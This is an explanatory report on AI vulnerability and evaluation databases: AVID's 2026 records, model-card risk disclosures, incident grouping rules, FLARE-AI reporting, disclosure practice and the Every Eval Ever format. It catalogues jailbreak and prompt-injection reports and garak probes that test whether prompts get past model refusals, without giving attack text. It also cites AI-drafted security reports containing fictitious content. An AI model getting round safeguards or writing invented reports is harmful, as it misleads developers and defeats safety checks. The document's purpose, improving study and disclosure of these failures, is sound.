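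At the fourth step she has to look outside AVID, because its report contains no mitigation. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists several general options, including further training on human feedback and filters on inputs and outputs. IBM's detectors are more specific, since she could download one and run it. So she can find mitigations to try, but none that anyone has matched to Kimi or to this test.

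The lookup fails at the last step because none of these resources has a result for Kimi on this toxicity test with a filter in place. On its page, MIT promises "supporting evidence" for each mitigation but doesn't explain what that consists of. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guidance for AI assistants that use its data is to separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness.

She could run the test herself with a filter, but 25 attempts would not be enough. Even if Kimi passed all 25, the improvement from two failures to none could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.49 on Fisher's exact test). If the filter cut the true failure rate from 8% to 4%, she would need about 550 attempts with the filter and 550 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. She would also have to count how many harmless replies the filter blocked, since a filter that blocked everything would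 prevent every failure.

A useful mitigation record would therefore contain results from the same test on the same model before and after the mitigation, the number of attempts, the mitigation's exact version and settings, and a measure of its drawbacks in ordinary use. Developers could fit most of this into two linked AVID Measurements, but AVID lacks a field that connects them and names the mitigation.

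### How many AVID records contain a mitigation

The available data are not enough to count the AVID records that include mitigations. AVID set out to hold mitigations, but the main fields in its *Auxiliary Classes* do not include one for them. Its public list of reports gives only the identifier, a short description, the report type and the date. Mitigation advice could still appear in a record's free text or in a page it refers to, so a count would require reading each record and its references.

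The answer would also depend on what counts as a mitigation. AVID-2026-R0058 concerns Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and according to its title the flaw affects only versions before 1.3.0. A reader can infer that the remedy is to update to 1.3.0 or later, although the title doesn't include that advice. If implied remedies count, many records based on CVE entries may qualify, because software flaws are usually fixed in a new version. Records of model behaviour rarely have such an obvious remedy.

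A keyword search for mitigations would wrongly include the record of the grandmother test, which contains the word "mitigation" because garak's detector is called MitigationBypass. That detector checks whether a prompt got past the model's refusals, so the record documents a safeguard that failed and does not propose a new one.

### What developers leave out

Developers know their models best, so they are an obvious source of missing information about failures and remedies. To examine what developers already publish about risk, Rao and colleagues collected the July 2024 versions of 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face. Using a keyword search, they found sections on risks or limitations in 64,116 of them, or 14%.

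About 85% of those sections had no substantive information on risk, usually because the developer had left the default template unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described actual risks, and many of these contained text copied from other cards. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the individual risks, then removed duplicates with software and by hand, leaving the 2,863 entries in the catalogue.

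They compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, all sorted into MIT's domains. The table gives each domain's share of its source. The first row combines two domains, and the researchers' figure in that row is 100% minus the shares of the other five.

| Domain | Developers (model cards) | Researchers (MIT repository) | Reported incidents |
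|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; system failures and limitations | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write too much about bias and technical limits and far too little about malicious use, relative to how often each appears in the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Researchers give more attention to malicious use and much more to effects on society as a whole, but less to misinformation.

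However, the incidents come largely from news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow decline in job quality. Rao and colleagues accept this and think the researchers' attention to slower harms is justified. The incident figures may therefore understate such harms, and perhaps also biased decisions that nobody outside a company sees.

Sorting errors could explain some of the smaller differences. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 developer risks and 83% of the entries in the MIT repository. Many of the mismatches with MIT's labels involved malicious use, misinformation and system failures, which are overlapping categories. Such errors could explain the gap between 10% and 13% for misinformation, but the gap between 4% and 22% for malicious use is probably too large.

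A database that relied on developers would probably have the same gaps. It would have many entries on bias and poor accuracy, which a developer can test on the model alone, and few on what other people do with the model after release. Many entries would also be too vague to act on. One model card for a video generator lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political deception or nothing harmful. Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk description at least specify the situation in which harm might occur. A submission form could require this and reject text copied from another model's card.

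AVID's 2026 reports skew towards software flaws and jailbreaks because most of them came from security researchers and scanning tools. Few fraud records in AVID would therefore be weak evidence that models are rarely used for fraud. Combining developers' reports with incident records and outside tests would fill some of these gaps, provided that someone checks the submissions.

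## How records are submitted, imported and reviewed

People write up and submit some of the failures recorded in AVID, while programs create other records by converting information from elsewhere. AVID started with submissions from people, but programs created most of the records it added in 2026. This affects what the database covers and how closely anyone has checked it.

### The routes into AVID

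A researcher who notices that a company's chatbot gives out other customers' addresses can report this through AVID's web form, which has 13 to 19 fields depending on her answers. Six are compulsory, according to *FLARE-AI*, which compares several organisations' reporting systems. AVID promises on its community page that its team will review her report, credit her and add the report to a new or existing vulnerability record, but it no longer creates new ones.

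She can also write the record herself in AVID's format and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's files on the code-hosting site GitHub. Majumdar offered both routes when AVID opened. A project's maintainers normally must accept a pull request before it takes effect, so a person can check records submitted this way too.

A vulnerability scanner can generate most of a report. One such scanner, garak, uses probes that each test for one weakness. The user runs garak on a model, then runs it again with an option that converts the log of the first run into AVID's format. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar describe the original process in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*. The user still had to submit the converted file through the web form, but they promised to add direct submission from the command line later.

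AVID's software kit, avidtools, now has several such converters, which AVID calls connectors. According to Majumdar, they can import garak scans, Inspect AI evaluations, case studies from MITRE ATLAS and CVE entries. For a CVE entry, the user supplies the CVE number, and the connector fetches the details from the NVD and rearranges them. In AVID's older documentation, the result is a vulnerability record, but AVID filed all the CVE entries it added in 2026 as reports. The NVD now adds details to only some CVEs, so some imported records may lack a severity score or a list of affected products until somebody fills them in.

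The newest connector needs only the web address of a page, such as a blog post about a flaw. An AI agent reads the page and drafts a complete report. Majumdar explains that almost all of AVID's early contributors disliked filling in the long form.

AVID promises to review reports sent through the form. Majumdar's announcement doesn't describe a similar review for imports or for drafts made from a web address, although somebody has to choose what to import and may well look over the results.

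Review matters most for the drafts, because a language model can add details that the original page does not contain. Willison (2025) quotes the security team of Django, a popular framework for building websites, as saying that many reports written with AI contained inaccurate or fictitious content. The team now requires people to disclose which AI tools they used and to verify that the flaw is real and reproducible. AVID's risk is probably smaller, since its connector summarises a page that a reviewer can open and compare with the draft. But readers can rely on that comparison only if they know somebody made it, so each record should state whether a program drafted it and who checked it.

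### What AVID added in the 2026 release

According to Majumdar, some of the 277 new reports came from Mileva, which publishes digests of AI security news that include CVEs. Others came from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for paying people who find flaws in AI systems, and from OpenClawCVEs, which collects flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The remaining sources were the security companies Wiz and Mindgard and The Browser Company, which makes web browsers.

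AVID's list does not mark which reports belonged to the release. The first 251 reports with 2026 numbers and 26 later ones that appear to come from Mindgard add up to exactly the announced total, so the table sorts the reports on the assumption that these made up the release.

| Source | Subject | Reports | Report types |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | One scan of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 88 | 88 Measurements |
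| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 66 | 54 Measurements, 12 Issues |
| Mileva | CVEs, mostly in AI tools and libraries | 58 | 58 Advisories |
| OpenClawCVEs | CVEs in one AI agent | 34 | 34 Advisories |
| Mindgard | Flaws in coding assistants, safety filters and other products | 26 | 26 Advisories |
| Wiz, The Browser Company and possibly others | Exposed data, a login flaw, a browser flaw and others | 5 | 3 Advisories, 2 Issues |
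| Total | | 277 | 142 Measurements, 121 Advisories, 14 Issues |

The assumption could be wrong. Majumdar also lists Inspect AI as a source, but the first Inspect AI report with a 2026 number is dated 11 March and falls outside this set.

None of the 277 is a Detection. AVID therefore added 142 reports labelled as measurements without marking any of the results as critical.

The list also doesn't reliably show when failures happened. The year in an AVID number is the year AVID added the report, and 82 of the 277 reports have an earlier date, going back to March 2024. The CVEs from Mileva end on 9 April 2025 and those on OpenClaw begin on 1 February 2026, with only one CVE in between. Because of AVID's choice of sources, a monthly plot of the CVEs would show a long quiet period followed by a surge.

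### Why a count of reports does not measure how unsafe a model is

Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 has more reports in the release than any other model because AVID scanned it with garak and published a separate report for each of the 88 probes. According to the *report (AVID)* page of garak's documentation, the converter works with evaluation results and average pass rates for each probe.

In later scans, too, the number of reports depended on the tests. By 23 March 2026, AVID had garak reports on six models from six companies. Five of the models had 88 reports each, one per probe. Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 had 71, but it was not necessarily safer. AVID lists no reports for the other 17 probes, including all eight in a group on attacks through web content, and gives no reason for the gap.

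A report can also contain a good result. Kimi passed 92% of the attempts in the toxicity test described earlier, but that report adds one to Kimi's total, just as a report of complete failure would.

Many of the probes also overlap. Seven of the 88 test whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, each for a different programming language or package collection. Another eight test whether it reproduces published text, using four sources in two formats. A model with one weakness could therefore do badly in seven or eight reports.

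Other sources divide their findings differently. At least 52 of the 66 reports from 0DIN cover several models, so one report can describe a failure of five products. Each of AVID's Inspect AI reports covers one model on one whole benchmark. By late March, garak accounted for 511 of the 707 reports with 2026 numbers (72%), so any total for the database mostly counts garak probes.

Separate reports for each probe are useful. A developer who writes only Python, for example, can compare models on the Python probe without reading the results for the other six languages. AVID could keep the separate reports and avoid the misleading totals by grouping all the results of a scan under one parent record.

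### How accurate the imported records are

Titles, labels and relevance can be checked from the list alone. Four of the 93 reports with CVE numbers have titles that are little more than the number: AVID-2026-R0001, R0042, R0051 and R0217. The first is titled "Vulnerability CVE-2024-0132". A developer who searches the list for a product by name will miss these reports. The import program probably inserts a stock title when it finds none in the source.

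Two reports on OpenClaw, R0241 and R0243, have the same title but different CVE numbers. They may describe two similar flaws, or one may have the wrong title. A reader has to look up both CVE entries to find out.

The report types are less reliable than the titles. All 93 CVE reports are Advisories, the type meant for findings from several incidents, although a typical CVE describes a single flaw. This suggests that the program assigns the label automatically. The labels also seem inconsistent among reports without CVE numbers. AVID's R0248, an Advisory, concerns a misconfigured database that exposed secret access keys, while R0249, an Issue, concerns an exposed database that leaked sensitive information. Nothing in the titles explains the different labels.

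Some entries have a doubtful connection to general-purpose AI:

- R0043 is a flaw in NI Vision Builder AI, software for checking manufactured goods with cameras. The "AI" in its name stands for Automated Inspection.
- R0040 is a flaw in Microsoft Account, a general sign-in system.
- R0041 is a flaw in Microsoft's Azure AI Face Service. This is certainly AI, but it analyses faces and does little else.
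- R0253 concerns Dia, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. The product is within AVID's scope, but the flaw is a missing notice when a page fills the screen, which could occur in any browser.

R0046, the GitLab flaw mentioned earlier, is another doubtful case.

Apart from the Advisory label, these problems affect a small share of the 277 reports, and none shows that the technical content is wrong. But a person could have corrected most of them within an hour or two, so probably either nobody read the imported titles before AVID published them, or AVID preferred to publish quickly and tidy up later.

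### The dispute over what counts as an AI vulnerability

Someone also needs to group the imports, but AVID has paused the vulnerability records designed for this because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Majumdar wants AVID to work with other organisations on a standard definition.

Part of the disagreement is about whether failures that need no attacker, such as gender bias, should count. The definitions of "vulnerability" and "hazard" collected in *FLARE-AI* illustrate the confusion, since both begin with a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The main difference is that security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard".

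The FLARE-AI team prefers the broader term "flaw", which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition avoids excluding anything important, but people can disagree about what an implicit policy requires.

A definition of a vulnerability also has to specify when two reports describe the same one. In ordinary software, programmers can often trace both reports to the same faulty lines of code, but this is rarely possible with a language model. If two differently worded questions both lead a chatbot to insult a customer, nobody may know whether the insults have the same cause. If one question leads five companies' models to insult customers, that could count as one vulnerability or five.

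The pause is defensible because AVID's vulnerability records already mix recurring failures with single events, and adding hundreds more without a clear rule would have made this worse. However, AVID does not need an agreed definition to group similar reports. It could, for example, create a provisional group for models that recommend nonexistent software packages. That group would contain 39 of the garak reports, covering all six models, and AVID could rename or split it once the definition is settled.

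### How the AI Incident Database groups reports

The AI Incident Database faces a similar problem, because ten newspapers may cover the same crash. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives its editors detailed rules, last updated on 1 October 2026. It defines a report as a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident as the database's own short account of an event.

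An editor enters the source first. She then searches the existing incidents for the companies, systems, places and distinctive phrases it mentions, and chooses what to do with it:

- If the source describes an event that is already in the database, she attaches it to that incident. A later lawsuit, recall or apology belongs there too.
- If it describes a different event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, she can record it as a variant of the earlier incident.
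- If the event differs in some important way, she creates a new incident and, where useful, links the two as related.
- If there is no specific event, she files the source as an issue, which means a hazard that has not yet caused known harm, or leaves it out.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator then investigates. The newspaper article and the regulator's notice both go under one incident. If another of the company's robotaxis blocks a different ambulance for a similar reason a month later, the second event is a variant of the first. An editor can still make it a separate incident if merging the two would hide something important, such as a different official response.

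Campaigns are harder to record as incidents. A group might use AI to produce hundreds of fake videos about an election, one of which leads to an official complaint. Atherton and McGregor allow one incident for the campaign and a linked one for that video, and the same article can support both. But editors should not create an incident for every video. Editors who cannot tell whether two sources describe the same event should keep the source and ask for a review.

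The database's software suggests pairs of entries for people, companies or systems that may be duplicates because their names are similar, and an editor decides whether to merge them. Similar names may instead belong to a company and its product, or to a parent company and its subsidiary. Because editors cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface, the rules require them to compare the incidents attached to both entries first.

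Editors can use software to fetch an article's text, but they must treat the result as a draft and compare it with the source. They must also open the source behind any quotation, date or web address that an AI tool supplies. AVID could adopt these rules for its web-address connector with little change.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare companies' safety without a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or miles driven. Merging two entries can also change a company's total even if no new incidents have occurred. The guide does not report how often two editors make the same decision about the same source.

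AVID could not copy these rules unchanged. An event has a date, a place and usually a victim, which help an editor recognise it in a second article, but a recurring failure may have none of these. The test for variants is closer to what AVID needs, but variants must involve the same system, so the test would split a failure that affects five companies' models into at least five groups. Most of AVID's 2026 reports would also not qualify as incidents, because the incident database normally excludes benchmark failures and security demonstrations that harmed nobody.

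### FLARE-AI and the choice of where to report

Someone who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell before any of these editors can see it. In 2026, researchers from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard, Hugging Face and other organisations presented FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system designed for this step.

The team first compared 12 existing systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, AVID and the AI Incident Database. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Most had no standard way of asking for the details that developers wanted. For example, a report that identifies the model only as Claude leaves out the version, the mode and whether the person used it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product.

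The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, since possessing the evidence may be a crime. The form uses the other two answers to classify the flaw as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and then shows the questions for that category.

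The form has up to 30 fields, of which the team describes six as the required core:

- an identifier for the reporter, although contact details are optional
- the AI system
- the class of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The person can just download it, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the person's answers, so it would suggest OpenAI for a report about one of OpenAI's models. It sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's software. It can also convert reports to other formats, including AVID's.

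This should save work when a flaw affects several companies, because the person who found it would otherwise have to fill in a separate form for each. There is still little evidence that it does. Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AVID, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some were security researchers, who used early versions to report real flaws they had found before. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option and of space to explain uploaded files, and the team fixed these problems.

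The paper does not state how many people filed such reports, how long they took or whether they did better than with existing forms. The team leaves the effects on reporting rates, sorting speed and coordination to future research. The tests therefore show that users helped improve the form, but not that more flaws will reach the right people or that developers will fix them sooner.

FLARE-AI could also increase the number of duplicates. Security researchers warned the team that many people might submit the same flaw with slightly different prompts or outputs. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because a search for identical text would miss these duplicates. But FLARE-AI does not keep reports centrally, so each recipient would have to compare the reports it receives separately. Copies of a single report are easier to detect because each file has its own identifier,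 which two databases can match if both keep it.

### Publishing a failure without helping people to misuse it

Developers need detail to reproduce a failure and check whether their own products have it, but the same detail can help someone cause the failure deliberately. This problem affects any public database and is worst when the flaw is serious and unfixed.

The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible, which investigates and prepares a fix. The details become public once the fix is available or an agreed period has passed. The prospect of publication gives the company a reason to act. According to *FLARE-AI*, research on ordinary software has found that disclosure by outsiders leads companies to release fixes sooner.

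When several companies are involved, a neutral organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can help. Its form includes a question about what access or other conditions an attack would require. People can use a pseudonym, but unless they object, CERT/CC shares their contact information with the affected companies.

The approach is harder to apply to AI. A developer may make a failure rarer without eliminating it, so there may be no clear date when the full details become safe to publish. The provider of an API model can change it without telling anyone, and outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the original failure. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

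One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. In FLARE-AI's design, developers receive the full technical information and incident databases receive only what is suitable for the public. A public record could still name the model, describe the failure, state how often it occurred and list any mitigation, while leaving out the exact inputs. That would be enough for many people choosing a model. Independent researchers would find the failure harder to check without the inputs, so the database would need a way to provide them on request.

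The added risk also depends on what is already public. AVID's CVE entries repeat information from a public list, and anyone can download garak and run the same probes, so withholding those records would protect very little. The case for delay is much stronger for a new flaw that affects several products and has no fix. The FLARE-AI team acknowledges that collecting many such flaws in one place would also attract attackers. Its decision not to store reports centrally reduces this danger, although every additional recipient is another place a report could leak from.

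The FLARE-AI survey examined AVID's form in July 2025 and found that AVID had a route to public disclosure but no process for sharing reports with the companies affected. Anyone who finds a serious, unfixed flaw should therefore contact the developer or a coordinator such as CERT/CC before submitting it to AVID.

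## A common format for evaluation results

A stored score helps a developer choose a model only if she can compare it with other people's scores on the same test. But two organizations can report very different scores for the same model on the same test. In 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, listed Meta's LLaMA 65B at 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Meta had reported about 64%.

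Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run MMLU. All three use the same questions and show the model five solved examples before each one. They differ slightly in the wording of the prompt, and much more in how they decide which answer the model picked.

| Program | How it finds the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark creators' own code | Compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and ignores everything else | 63.6% | 55.8% |
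| HELM | Lets the model write its answer, which must be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| lm-eval-harness, January 2023 | Compares the probabilities of the four full answers, each a letter followed by its text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The leaderboard used lm-eval-harness. When a program adds up the probabilities of every word in an answer, the score depends on the answer's wording and length as well as the model's knowledge. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B with two of the three programs but lost with the other. Volunteers later updated lm-eval-harness to match the original code, so a reader needs to know which version produced an old score to interpret it.

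One remedy is for a single organisation to test every model in the same way. Stanford CRFM, which maintains HELM, took this approach in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It used the same prompts for all models except Claude and published the raw prompts and answers.

Developers still publish their own scores, and their methods keep changing. According to the forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI tested its o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition, by taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem. For o3 it used 8 answers, and for GPT-5 it seems to have dropped the voting and let the model use tools. A reader who sees only the three scores would attribute the whole difference to the models.

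### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the Every Eval Ever project in February 2026. The coalition leaves evaluators free to test as they like, but asks them to describe what they did in a common format. The idea came from a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

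In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) chose the fields using structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110 more. They included a field if a harness or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary to interpret or reuse a score, and they expected other people to be able to report it in future.

Here is how somebody could record the lower LLaMA score. The example leaves out web addresses and most optional fields.

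```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1780000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "lm-eval-harness", "version": "e47e01b"},
  "model_info": {"id": "meta/llama-65b", "developer": "meta"},
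  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "MMLU",
    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "MMLU", "source_type": "url"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.488},
    "generation_config": {"additional_details": {"num_fewshot": "5"}}
  }]
}
```

The source block records who produced the result and how it reached the database. Each result is marked either "documentation", meaning that the contributor copied the score from a paper, web page or leaderboard, or "evaluation_run", meaning that the score came from a test log. The evaluator can be the model's developer (first party), someone independent (third party) or the contributor. This matters because developers have an interest in good scores.

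The model block records the model's name and, if known, how the evaluator reached it. For a model behind an API, the contributor names the platform, such as OpenAI or Together. For a model on the evaluator's own machine, the contributor gives the name and version of the engine, the program that runs the model. Two providers can get different outputs from the same model, so the model's name alone may not explain a difference in scores.

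Generation settings include the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, and the maximum length of an answer. The example has no temperature because lm-eval-harness compared probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. A field for extra details records the five solved examples.

Each result includes the type of number used for the score, its possible range and whether lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 would be fairly good as the share of toxic replies but poor as the share of programming problems solved. For ratings such as low, medium and high, the contributor enters a number for each level and a key to the numbers.

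Finally, a contributor can attach a second file with instance-level data, one line for each test item. A line can hold the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer, the score and, for an agent, every tool it used. It can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt and the reference answer. If two people number the same questions differently, an analyst can still match the questions by their hashes.

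Every Eval Ever improves on AVID's records in some ways. For example, it requires a score, whereas the AVID page on WinoBias discussed earlier reports only that the bias is significant. But the main fields in Every Eval Ever do not mark any score as a failure or connect it to a mitigation.

### Design choices and their costs

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most results already published. Contributors can leave out unknown settings and put information that fits no field under extra details.

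Every run gets its own random identifier. The project doesn't build identifiers from the model, benchmark and settings because no fixed list of settings captures everything that can change a score, so runs that differ could share an identifier. Conflicting results therefore remain separate records. The two LLaMA scores would both be valid records naming different harnesses, and the maintainers would not rule on which is correct. A reader could see that the harnesses differ, but would still have to read their code to find out why the scores do.

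With this approach, analysts have to remove duplicates themselves. Suppose a paper reports 63.7% for LLaMA 65B, a leaderboard copies the number, and another website copies it from the leaderboard. Together with the 48.8% result, the database might then hold four records of two runs. The four records average 60.0%, and the two runs average 56.3%. Neither average means much, since the runs used different scoring methods, but the first also counts the higher score three times, as though three people had confirmed it.

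EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which collects feedback on the format up to July 2026, lists 79 open comments. Several concern problems that would affect an analysis:

- The format has no flag for averages. Global MMLU Lite reports a score for each language and one for all languages together, and a program cannot easily tell them apart.
- Contributors interpret the evaluator's relationship to the model inconsistently. If a website such as LLM Stats passes on a score that a developer produced, it is unclear whether the record should count as first-party or third-party.
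- The harness name is free text, and people who used their own code filled it in with "a lot of different things".

Inconsistent names also distort the project's statistics. Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 models with the most results has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 results) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604). If these are the same model, combining them would move it from seventh place to second, just ahead of GPT-4. The list also has separate entries for "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro", and one for "Human".

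### Converters and what validation cannot catch

The project has converters for the harnesses HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, since few people would type such records by hand. Contributors have written others for leaderboards, including AlpacaEval, RewardBench and SWE-bench Verified.

The converter for lm-eval-harness reads a results file and creates one record for each task with a numeric score. It splits labels such as "exact_match,none" into the metric and the filter that the harness applied to the answers, and attaches the standard error to the score. lm-eval-harness records whether higher is better and Every Eval Ever records whether lower is better, so the converter reverses the value. HELM spreads its information over at least four files, so the HELM converter has to assemble each record from several files.

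A validation program then checks that a submission has all the required fields, that each contains the right type of data and that any attached files exist. It warns of likely duplicates but does not reject them. A maintainer reviews the submission before it enters the database.

The automatic checks don't compare scores with their sources. If a contributor typed 0.884 instead of 0.488 in the example above, the record would still pass, because it would have every required field and a score within the permitted range. A maintainer could catch the mistake by opening the source, but nobody is likely to do that for hundreds of thousands of scores.

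Converters can introduce errors of this kind too. If the log from lm-eval-harness has no numeric score for a test item, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. The resulting line is valid, but it records missing data as a failure by the model. Leaving the score blank would be safer, but the format currently requires a scoring outcome for every item.

Comparing records can expose some errors. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores from the database to the pages where people download models. Before proposing a change, the tool flags any existing scores on the same benchmark that differ. A person must then approve the submission. The tool covers only four benchmarks so far, and differing scores may reflect different settings rather than errors, as they did for LLaMA.

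Developers can hide results on their own Hugging Face pages, so an unfavourable score may be missing there. Someone looking for evidence of a model's weaknesses should also search the full database.

### What the database holds and what it lacks

On 4 May 2026 the database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues report more than 200,000 aggregate results (scores for whole tests or parts of tests), and elsewhere about 230,000. The counts of models and benchmarks are approximate because the names are inconsistent. For example, the most frequent "benchmark" is the Artificial Analysis API, a data feed that combines scores from many tests.

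About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. This gives the database wide coverage, but a result copied from a paper can include only the settings that the paper mentions. The table shows how often some important fields are filled in.

| Field | Average share filled in | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address or dataset | 96% | Where to check what the test contained |
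| Metric identifier | 77% | Exactly which metric the evaluator used |
| Number of test items | 30% | How far chance could have moved the score |
| Inference platform | 27% | Which provider ran the model |
| Temperature | 23% | How random the outputs were |
| Maximum output length | 23% | Whether long answers were cut off |
| Number of model parameters | 3% | How large the model is |

Omitting the number of test questions can matter as much as omitting a setting. A 3-point lead could easily be due to chance on a test of 100 questions, but probably not on one of 10,000.

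These percentages are macro-averages. Batzner and colleagues calculated the share of filled-in rows for each of the 31 formats and then averaged the 31 shares, so a format with 50 rows counts as much as one with 100,000. A micro-average counts every row equally. Suppose one format has 990 rows that never name the platform and another has 10 rows that always do. The macro-average would be 50%, but the micro-average would be 1%.

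Similarly, in the real data, the platform's macro-average is 27%, but Batzner and colleagues report that 98% of all rows omit the platform or mark it as unknown. Their detailed breakdown implies that even fewer rows name it, roughly 1% (2,383 of about 229,600). The formats that name the platform evidently tend to be small, while the results from papers are numerous and mostly omit it.

IBM Research reports that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all rows and the second is an average that weights each format equally. When both are averaged by format, the rates are close, at 27% for the platform and 23% for the settings. It also seems unfair to blame only model providers, since most of the results came from papers.

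Some fields are blank because they do not apply. A run on the evaluator's own machine should name an engine instead of a platform, and a test that compares probabilities may have no temperature setting. Batzner and colleagues do not report how many blanks are like this, but most are probably missing information, given how rarely papers report such settings.

Evaluation software could fill many of these gaps by saving the settings automatically. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, has a proposal to use the Every Eval Ever format for its own evaluation results. If other projects did the same, new records would be more complete, but the settings used for many older scores are probably lost.

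The database also covers failures less than abilities. None of its 25 most frequent benchmarks mainly tests bias, toxicity or privacy, though RewardBench has a section on safety. Excluding human results, five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. GPT-4o has 4,443 results, nearly four times as many as the next entry. An engineer who wants to know whether a little-known open-weight model insults customers may well find no relevant results.

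### Comparing the cost and accuracy of agents

Batzner and colleagues tried several analyses on the pooled data, including reruns of old tests, a comparison of different versions of one metric, and a study of agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and controls what happens after each step. Developers can often choose the two separately.

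On CocoaBench, a test of agents on varied digital tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds. Codex cost about $0.70 and took 378 seconds per task, while OpenClaw cost about $1.00 and took 502 seconds. With the benchmark's own scaffold, the same model scored only 36.6% and cost more, at about $2.30 per task.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research:

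| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |

A developer who chose CORE-Agent for Opus 4.1 and kept it for Opus 4.5 would have concluded that the newer model was worse. Opus 4.5 was nearly twice as accurate with Claude Code as with CORE-Agent, and the test cost about half as much.

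With the common format, one program can now read both sets of results, which will matter more as the number of agent benchmarks grows. Batzner and colleagues say that their analyses were not feasible without a common format. That seems too strong for this analysis, since each comparison stays within a single benchmark whose organisers had already published the scores and costs.

### Item response theory

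A more demanding analysis needs the result for every question. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for human exams, estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In the simplest version, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If the model's ability is 1 point above the difficulty, it is about 73%, and if it is 1 point below, about 27%. A computer starts with a table of right and wrong answers and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain it.

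An evaluator could use the estimates to make a shorter and cheaper test by choosing questions close to the level of the models being compared. A question that nearly every model gets right is little help in telling which of two strong models is better.

Batzner and colleagues applied the method to three benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions (198 questions, 69 models)
- JudgeBench, which tests models as judges of other models' answers (350 questions, 55 models)
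- Wordle Arena, which uses a word-guessing game (63 puzzles, 46 models)

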